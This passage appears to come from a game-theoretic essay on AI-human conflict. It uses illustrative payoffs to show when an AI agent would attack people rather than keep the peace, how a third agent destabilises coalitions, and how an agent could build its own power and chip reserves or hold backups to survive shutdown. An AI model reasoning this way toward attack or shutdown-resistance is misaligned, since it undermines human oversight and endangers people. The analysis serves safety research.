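| Payoff from attacking a peaceful side, A (illustrative) | Confidence needed to choose peace |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | No amount is enough |
| 3,000 | Certainty |
| 2,500 | 67% |
| 2,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 33% |

Once A, the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent, falls below the 3,000 from mutual peace for both sides, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Peace can then last, although each side still attacks if it expects an attack. This requires the agent and people to need each other. If only the agent needs people, they still do best by attacking, and the agent knows this. As the agent learns to manage without people, its A rises back towards 5,000. Once it passes 3,000, the agent has a reason to attack even if it trusts them completely.

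The human side also consists of several players with different payoffs. A company that shut down its best model might lose the market to a rival, so it has a reason for restraint that humanity as a whole lacks. A government might care more about keeping its power grid running. An agent that defeated its developer would still have to deal with that government and with other companies' models, so attacking is less attractive unless one of them would take the agent's side.

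Adding a third player can make any settlement unstable. Suppose people, an early agent and a later agent are dividing 90 units, and any two of them can defeat the third. If people and the early agent agree to take 45 each, the later agent can offer the early one 50 and keep 40. People can then make a better offer to one of the agents, and whoever is left out of any division can do the same. Redwood Research thinks that people have an important advantage because they can make a deal with the early agent before the later one exists. But they would have to make the agreement hard to leave, or the later agent could still outbid them.

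Players can also guard themselves instead of attacking or trusting each other. Suppose each side can give up 300 to do so, which leaves it with 2,700 if the other side is peaceful and 1,000 if the other attacks. When A, the payoff from attacking a peaceful side, is 2,500, guarding brings more than A and at least as much as fighting an attacker. A nervous side can therefore protect itself without striking first. If A were still 5,000, attacking a peaceful side would bring much more than guarding, so guarding helps only when the two sides already depend on each other.

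An agent could end that dependence by building a power station and storing spare chips as a precaution. It would then lose less by doing without people, and its A might rise from 2,500 to 4,000, so it would gain more from attacking than from peace. Backups in several human-run data centres would be safer for both sides, because the agent could survive a shutdown by any one owner but would still need people to keep the other centres running.
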